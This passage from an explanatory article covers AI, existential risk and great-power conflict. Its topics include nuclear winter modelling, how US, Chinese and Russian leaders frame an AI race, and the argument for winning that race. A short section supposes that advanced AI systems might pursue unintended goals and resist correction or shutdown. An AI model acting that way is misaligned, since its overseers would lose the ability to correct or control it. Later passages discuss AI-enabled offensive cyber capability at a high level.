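# Existential risk and great-power conflict in military and strategic thinking about AI

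## What existential risk and great-power war mean in the debate about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as recognising images, writing software or planning a route. For more than a decade, strategists, scientists and political leaders have argued about how it will affect relations between the strongest states, chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Some say that whichever state leads in AI will lead the world. Others warn that it could cause a war between nuclear powers or threaten human survival. Many treat it as a military technology that armed forces should buy, test and counter like any other.

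People disagree partly because they use "AI" for very different things. Narrow AI works within one domain, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the estimated dates have since moved much closer, and that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. They also explain that some people expect superintelligence to follow quickly because AI systems that help design better AI systems could set off a self-reinforcing "intelligence explosion". The first state to go through one might gain a decisive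 strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others.

### How a description suggests a policy

A framing describes an issue in a way that identifies its cause, what is at stake and the appropriate response. Suppose a company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in software faster than any human team. An official who calls it a weapon will want to keep it secret, deny rivals the chips to build their own, and give it to the cyber forces. A sales director who calls it a product will want to release it widely with few rules, since every bank and hospital could use it to repair its systems. A safety researcher who calls it a danger to everyone will ask for outside testing, restricted access and perhaps an agreement with foreign governments, because it could do damage everywhere in anyone's hands, or by acting against its operators' intentions.

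All three people may have the facts about the model right, but they differ in what they leave out. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The danger he sees is that somebody else might win. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, links the product to the contest between countries when he speaks of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues object that a race could also end with no human winner, and that an analysis that omits this outcome is badly incomplete.

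### Existential risk and three routes to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Under the definition in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the standard philosophical treatment, a disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered. A worldwide tyranny that could never end would count, even if it killed nobody. Ord put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. People use terms less precisely in public argument about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that those who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, which is one reason their figures are hard to compare.

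AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by three routes.

The direct route to existential catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot correct. This could happen without war or rivalry. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so the system may pursue a goal they did not intend once it is in use. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. A superintelligent system would therefore have reasons to resist correction even if it bore people no ill will.

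War is another way AI could lead to catastrophe. AI might help to cause a nuclear war by shortening the time leaders have to decide, by feeding them false or misread information, or by taking over part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. It might also make a government fear that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. The government might then consider preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to pre-empt an imminent attack. The weapons would cause the deaths, and the software that helped to cause the war could be quite ordinary.

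The remaining route depends on Ord's distinction between existential risks and risk factors. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, following his book, defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Rivalry over AI could be one. Companies and governments that fear losing may cut safety tests short, hide failures from each other and refuse agreements that all of them would prefer. The rivalry does not kill anyone directly, but it makes a loss of control or an engineered pandemic more likely and harder to stop.

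Actual fighting could add to the pressure, even in smaller wars. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe how a combatant short of time and staff might deploy a poorly tested system, give it wider powers, and then struggle to notice when it misbehaves. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis. It would matter only if such combatants obtained highly capable systems and if safer systems were noticeably slower or weaker.

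The routes call for different remedies. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications of missile tests, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. They make accidental nuclear war less likely but do not correct an AI system with the wrong goals. Better training methods could correct those goals without reducing the nuclear danger.

### Why a great-power war might be an existential matter

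Great-power war means direct armed conflict between the strongest states. The three states at the centre of this debate all have nuclear weapons. Kempkey and colleagues observe that most research on advanced AI and war concentrates on them for that reason, and think it has neglected smaller wars, which can draw the great powers in. Whether a great-power war could threaten humanity as a whole depends more on soot than on blast and radiation. If enough soot from burning cities rose above the weather, into the stratosphere, it would stay there for years, block sunlight and cool the ground. Scientists in the 1980s named this effect "nuclear winter".

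In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers published the main estimate of the resulting famine. They ran six scenarios, five of them wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth and largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and warheads also fall on China.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on urban targets | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
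|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest case, world crop production falls by around 90 per cent three to four years after the war. To estimate deaths, the modellers also assumed that international food trade stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can, and the rest receive nothing. The last column gives the number of people who receive nothing, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

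Some of these choices make the result too grim, such as leaving out farmers switching to hardier crops, greenhouses, and food from seaweed or mushrooms. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which would make the result worse. The ultraviolet damage could be large. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations of the case with 150 million tonnes of soot in which the world loses about 75 per cent of its ozone at the worst point. In the regional wars, trade matters a great deal. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million.

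Scientists disagree most about the first column of the table. Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires in the smallest scenario, a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got a climate response similar to that in earlier work. But their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below roughly 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. None of their runs produced a nuclear winter. So the disagreement is mainly about the fires, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also concludes after comparing the rival models.

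At Lawrence Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns. In their model, the soot from 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre fell out quickly and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier models. Nobody has measured well how much fuel would burn in a modern city.

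Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian scientists mostly find severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from an assertive nuclear posture, mostly play it down. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it does not show that they are wrong, and the Livermore team did report cooling in its heavy-fuel case. Both laboratory studies dealt with a hundred small weapons, so neither shows what thousands of larger ones would do.

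At the request of Congress, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review found that the climate system is relatively well understood, that fires and human behaviour are much less so, and that the uncertainties add up from one step to the next. Its committee also thought states would use about half of their arsenals. Its large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the 5.3 billion estimate. That estimate is best read as the outcome of a very large war that produces a great deal of soot, not as a forecast for nuclear war in general. A United Nations panel is also due to report in 2027.

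Extinction would not necessarily follow. Even the worst case in the table leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, and the modellers found that Australia would fare far better than most countries. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord said only that "some existential risk" remains from it. By his definition, the risk also depends on whether survivors could rebuild, which a model of crops and fish cannot predict.

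The case for treating great-power war as a risk factor is stronger, because it does not depend on famine. Such a war would end most cooperation between the states best placed to control dangerous technologies. It would also give each of them reasons to develop those technologies quickly, which is how the Second World War led to nuclear weapons.

### Four terms from nuclear strategy

A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A government that builds missiles because it fears attack cannot prove that it will never fire first, so its neighbour builds missiles too. Both have then spent money and are more afraid than before. AI may make this problem worse. Intelligence agencies can count aircraft and silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.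 Each side may then prepare for the worst case it can imagine.

Deterrence discourages an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. In the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal large enough that the other would fear a catastrophic reply. The threat works only if the other side believes that the country making it is able and willing to carry it out. Deterrence also depends on someone weighing the harm against the gain, so it offers little protection against a false alarm or an order sent by mistake.

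Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States seek it by hiding weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers, so that no first strike can destroy them all. A state without it has to worry that it must use its weapons early or lose them, so analysts ask whether AI could find the hidden weapons. The dispute over soot also affects how dangerous a first strike would be for the attacker. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that smoke from a successful first strike could ruin the attacker even if the enemy could not retaliate, an idea that Ross says later scientists called "self-assured destruction".

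Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for new arms. It can exist even between deeply hostile states. It depends as much on what governments believe as on what their weapons can do. A leader who wrongly thinks that an enemy's AI has located his submarines may act as hastily as one who is right.

### How two literatures met

Until recently, different people wrote about military AI and about superintelligence. Researchers in strategic studies wrote about narrow AI systems held by states. They studied autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and human control, the requirement that people, not software, make a given decision to use force. (A "human in the loop" is the strictest common form of this requirement.) They also studied nuclear deterrence. RAND's *How Might Artificial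 Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* is an early example. The World Economic Forum (2018) described it to general readers as a study of how computers, even without killer robots, might upset the basic rules of deterrence and lead people into devastating decisions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the other literature. Bostrom asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people, whether the first project to build such a machine could dominate the world, and whether anyone could control the machine. This work discussed states mostly as possible builders of such machines.

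Debates about existential risk and great-power war began to overlap in earnest in 2024. Kempkey and colleagues date the growth of research on advanced AI and war from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that year by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The essay argued that democracies had to reach superintelligence first. A few months later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, international relations scholars had concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI. Some now took up the claims about AGI and superintelligence. In a 2025 RAND collection cited by Rendall and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued that faster progress towards AGI could strengthen strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warned that unrestrained competition risked disaster. James Fearon, known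 for his work on why states fight, argued that countermeasures could keep nuclear deterrents safe even from a superintelligent opponent.

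## What leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow say about AI and power

### How Washington came to speak of a race

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That September President Vladimir Putin of Russia said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, as Meyer (2017) reported for Fortune. Writers on AI and power still repeat the remark.

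The Chinese plan worried Americans. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu dates their fear of losing a race with China to the plan's publication. Four years later the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

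AGI became central to this thinking after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Lu writes that officials came to believe AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. The congressional commission on China took the same view in November 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

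The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed what winning meant. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Several officials did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack consists of chips, data storage and AI models. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting it worldwide as the administration's new priority.

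Officials who talk of winning the AI race can disagree about whether to sell chips to China, because they mean different things by winning. An official who expects one country to reach AGI and keep its lead for ever will want to deny China chips. One who thinks of the race as a contest for customers may prefer to sell them, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American hardware.

### Washington after Mythos

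In the spring of 2026, before Trump's state visit to China, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the American and Chinese governments were discussing an emergency channel for AI. The newspaper attributed the discussions to shared alarm over Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic. Mythos was so good at breaking into computer systems that people in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue an earlier dialogue with Beijing and had found little interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

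But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the same newspaper that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

Trump has used both kinds of language since then, sometimes within a day. On 13 September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed negative forces for stirring up the issue (etnet, Hong Kong, *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president" (Chitwood,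 *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). That month he also told a technology conference by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Trump's interview with CBS on 8 November changed his position less than the headlines suggested. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, but he did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and he said he would work with them on safeguards. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, the interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some heads of AI companies put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway,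 that the danger was less real than people claimed, and that the Justice Department could manage it. Lautier contrasts these remarks with an order of December 2025 in which Trump told the same department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Trump also asserted that "China has no guardrails" (*Financial Express*). That is hard to reconcile with China's published rules, and Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. The claim is still important to Trump's argument, because if China accepts no limits, any limit at home seems to give it an advantage.

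Later that month, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and added, "We have to be careful." VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported these remarks along with his statement that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". So he accepts national oversight as long as it does not cause the United States to lose its lead.

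Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because he says there is nothing artificial about it. The White House was using his name for the whole field when it announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China in September. The phrase is not evidence that the government expects superintelligence as researchers use the term.

### What Beijing says

Chinese officials combined the two vocabularies earlier. In a 2021 position paper, they warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of strategy. In the March 2026 five-year plan, which gives AI a central place, they called on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". After President Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington in September, the Chinese government's account included the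 sentence "AI must be kept under human control". At a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi had also asked for a people-centred approach and a global framework based on consensus, The Tribune reported in *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns*.

On 14 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied to Amodei's essay by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, in the official English of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Where the English has "fear-mongering", the Chinese text printed by etnet has a phrase that literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". This could refer to talk of a threat from China as well as talk of a threat from machines, so the reply need not mean that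 Beijing thinks fears of AI are foolish. Amodei had written about both threats. He said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asked Washington to go on withholding advanced chips. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

A day later Guo was asked again about the American calls to slow down. He said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), and pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued that Monday. He did not take up the proposal to slow development on either day. Beijing's public position is that AI is dangerous enough to need safeguards, that countries should agree on them mainly through the United Nations, and that American companies and officials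 should not decide how fast China may develop AI.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Whatever Chinese officials say, many people in Washington assume that China is trying to build AGI first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that they suspect "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

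Most of the public evidence suggests that Beijing is more interested in using AI widely than in building AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy for the technology, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, as Lu notes in Transformer. It aims to put AI to work across industry to support growth and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan has one cautious phrase on AGI, that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may be less ambitious than an American reader would think, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country through wide use.

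Investment and chip allocation also suggest that China is not racing to build AGI. Sheehan pointed out in the spring that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at around $20 billion. A state programme to build AGI would have to gather a very large number of advanced chips in a few places, and Lu reports no concerted government move to do so. Sullivan thinks the Chinese leadership is less convinced by AGI. People who attended the 2024 meeting between the American and Chinese governments in Geneva recalled that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls.

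Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in those talks, disagrees. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because its leaders chose to be. He says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said openly that they want to build AGI.

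The two sides largely agree on what China is doing now but disagree about what it would do with more chips. If Sullivan is right, it would use them for factories, robots and online services. If Remler is right, it would use them for larger general models, and American export controls are holding back a competitor that would otherwise be pursuing AGI hard. China's current behaviour can't show which of them is right, because a government that wants AGI but lacks the chips to build it may act much like one that doesn't want it.

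Some evidence suggests that China's leaders really do prefer to focus on adoption. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state has directed the computing power it has towards specific applications. That would be a strange choice if the leadership secretly believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change, because Mythos showed that a general model can be a potent weapon in cyberspace, and a leadership that cares about practical uses would want that capability too.

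### Moscow and smaller states

Putin has withdrawn at least the conclusion of his famous statement that the leading country in AI would become master of the world. At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, he recalled the statement and said that the situation had changed "dramatically". Possessing the newest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority", he said, in the translation given by Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He said a country also had to reorganise its economy and administration around AI. *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state news agency TASS, reports that he described AI as a future public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize".

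Putin has good reason to say that first place does not decide the matter, because Russia cannot come first. He admitted in the same speech that some countries invest far more money than Russia, according to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). He may still be right, and Chinese planners also believe that wide use counts for more than owning the best model.

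Putin still describes the stakes for Russia as existential. In April 2026, he told a meeting on AI that the country's sovereignty, and before long the existence of the Russian state, would depend on its keeping pace with global change, according to Novosti's *PUTINOVA PORUKA*. This claim concerns the survival of a state rather than existential risk to humanity. He fears dependence on foreign suppliers, who could press a "button" and stop everything, and on foreign models, which could quietly teach Russians foreign values. He wants Russia to use "sovereign" models that Russians build and control. He also acknowledged that AI agents could do harm in the military sphere and asked for a list of actions that AI may not take without a human, but he opposed "excessive bans".

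Governments with no realistic chance of coming first find the idea of a single AI race less useful. As part of its work with the country's defence ministry, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs published an analysis by Späth (2026) in *The Great AI Game*, subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". According to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, middle powers that want to avoid being overshadowed by Washington or Beijing see AI as a way to create a world with several centres of power. The race framing is dangerous for them because it leaves them little to decide beyond which supplier to choose.

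### Who spread the story of a race

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how common this language is. In *Contending Frames*, they searched more than seven million articles published between 2012 and 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition between powers, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush, and as the end of work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Killer robots were nearly as common as competition in 2015 but the rarest of the four by 2020.

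Their least quoted result is that more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four frames, nor any other that the researchers could identify. Many were plain financial reporting. So competition dominated only the small part of the coverage that dealt with what AI meant for the world. The researchers, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also found that newspapers and magazines for general readers had converged on competition, while specialist foreign-policy outlets had become more varied. The data stop before ChatGPT and the export controls, and they cover only the press, so they don't show how governments talk today.

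*When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is about the people who promoted the story. Lu sets out much of its argument in Transformer. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars in government funds to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission for the 2025 Action Plan,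 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them backing from the US government and perhaps from others.

These episodes show that companies used the story when it helped them, but not that they invented it or that officials would have believed anything different without them. China really had published a plan to lead in AI, and Lu accepts that some of the people who tell the story are sincere. Companies also drew opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic argued that beating China required strict chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The story does not dictate either policy, but it does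 make it easier to win support for a proposal. As Samm Sacks of the research institute New America put it, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even where no race exists, because it helps start one. Their reasoning follows the security dilemma, except that talk alone can set it off. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, repeats the warning. The claim is true only if the talk changed what Washington does and Washington's actions then made Beijing race.

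There is good evidence that this talk affected domestic rules in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Trump's adviser Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Biden, through the order, had "hamstrung" American companies without considering whether China would restrict its own.

It is harder to tell whether fears about AGI led to the export controls of October 2022. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the controls followed from a change in 2021 and 2022, when American concern about the misuse of AI narrowed into concern about China, including the fear that it might reach AGI first. In Lu's account, senior officials began to take AGI seriously mainly after ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls. Both may be right about different people,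 since a few of the officials who designed the controls had thought about AGI for years. But ordinary military rivalry could have produced much the same policy.

Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures each provoke the next, and Phenomenal World judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The restrictions also damaged trust. Sullivan says the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal for limits as a trap. Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared, and a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one conversation, but it is close to a direct observation of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted.

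After nine years, this talk has not produced a visible Chinese sprint towards AGI. Beijing has responded by pushing for its own chips and wide adoption of AI. Some of the rivalry also predates the talk, since China's 2017 plan came before most of the American speeches that critics blame. Imbrie and colleagues complicate this timeline a little, because they found that foreign-policy writing about AI had already hardened between 2012 and 2015.

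Talk of a race has made it easier to remove American safety rules and to justify Chinese suspicion, and it has strengthened a contest over chips that would probably have existed anyway. The stronger claim, that talk alone pushes the two governments into a race for superintelligence, lacks evidence on the Chinese side. Such talk has not prevented cooperation either. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI risks in the same month that Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins.

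## The case for winning the race

Those who want to win the race argue that a democracy must reach the most advanced AI first, because nobody could undo a rival's victory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thinks superintelligence could destroy humanity and that a large American lead is the best protection. Some military writers agree. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for a philosophy of war that would let the free world win the race to AGI and avert the existential risks.

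The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can do AI research, so the leading developer will be able to speed up its own progress.
2. A lead of months in AI will then become a lead of years in weapons, cyber operations and industry.
3. An authoritarian rival with such a lead would use it to coerce other countries.
4. If one side holds back, the other can still go ahead.
5. Therefore the democracies should get there first, by as wide a margin as they can.

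The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a lead brought only a temporary advantage, for example, a rival's success would be unwelcome but not fatal, and there would be less reason to hurry.

### How months could become years

An intelligence explosion could be fast because many copies of an AI system as good as a human researcher could run at once, day and night. Aschenbrenner expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

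If AI speeds up research, a short lead in AI could become a longer lead in military technology. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. If a rival got the same AI a year later, the leader would make ten years of progress in that year while the rival made one, so the rival would end the year nine years behind.

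Nick Bostrom's account of decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* also depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish it before a second had begun, and even a small lead might let that project dominate the world. If it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time.

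Nobody knows which is more likely. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of its effect so far and no sound way to project it. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

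### What the leader would have

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

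He also expects an industrial advantage. Robots would build more robots, the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leading country could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country that used AI to put fusion power on the grid could "own the economy of the world".

Factories take time to build, so Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive relies mainly on hacking. The first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had used the systems for much else. He also believes the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon rejects this second claim in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

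The comparison with 1991 leaves out the work of turning a lead in AI into military strength. The coalition had already bought its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a lead in AI begins in a laboratory. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb AI. He compared those forces to a guest at a feast who cannot open his jaw. Aschenbrenner accepts that many frictions could slow things down, but he thinks an advantage far short of godlike would still be decisive.

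Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND use the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that appears suddenly and gives whoever has it first a decisive edge. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives possible examples, including a cyberattack that disarms the enemy, sensors that reveal its whole nuclear arsenal, and an AGI that outthinks human commanders. It also cautions that nobody can predict what such a weapon would look like.

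In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Mitre (2025) drew on his paper with Predd and listed wonder weapons first among the problems. But he also told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. A government worried about wonder weapons will hurry its laboratories, while one persuaded by this history will put more effort into changing its armed forces, even if another country makes the discovery.

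### A first cyber strike, step by step

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Mitre's version would only prevent the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack, leaving it with its aircraft, missiles and any nuclear weapons.

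To carry out the strike, the attacker would first need AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Developers have shown that this is possible, most famously with Anthropic's Mythos. According to Just Security, the security company Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level offensive tasks until mid-2025 but succeeded 60 per cent of the time by late autumn. The skill also spreads quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI of April 2026 made such capabilities far more widely available, even to people without expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit.

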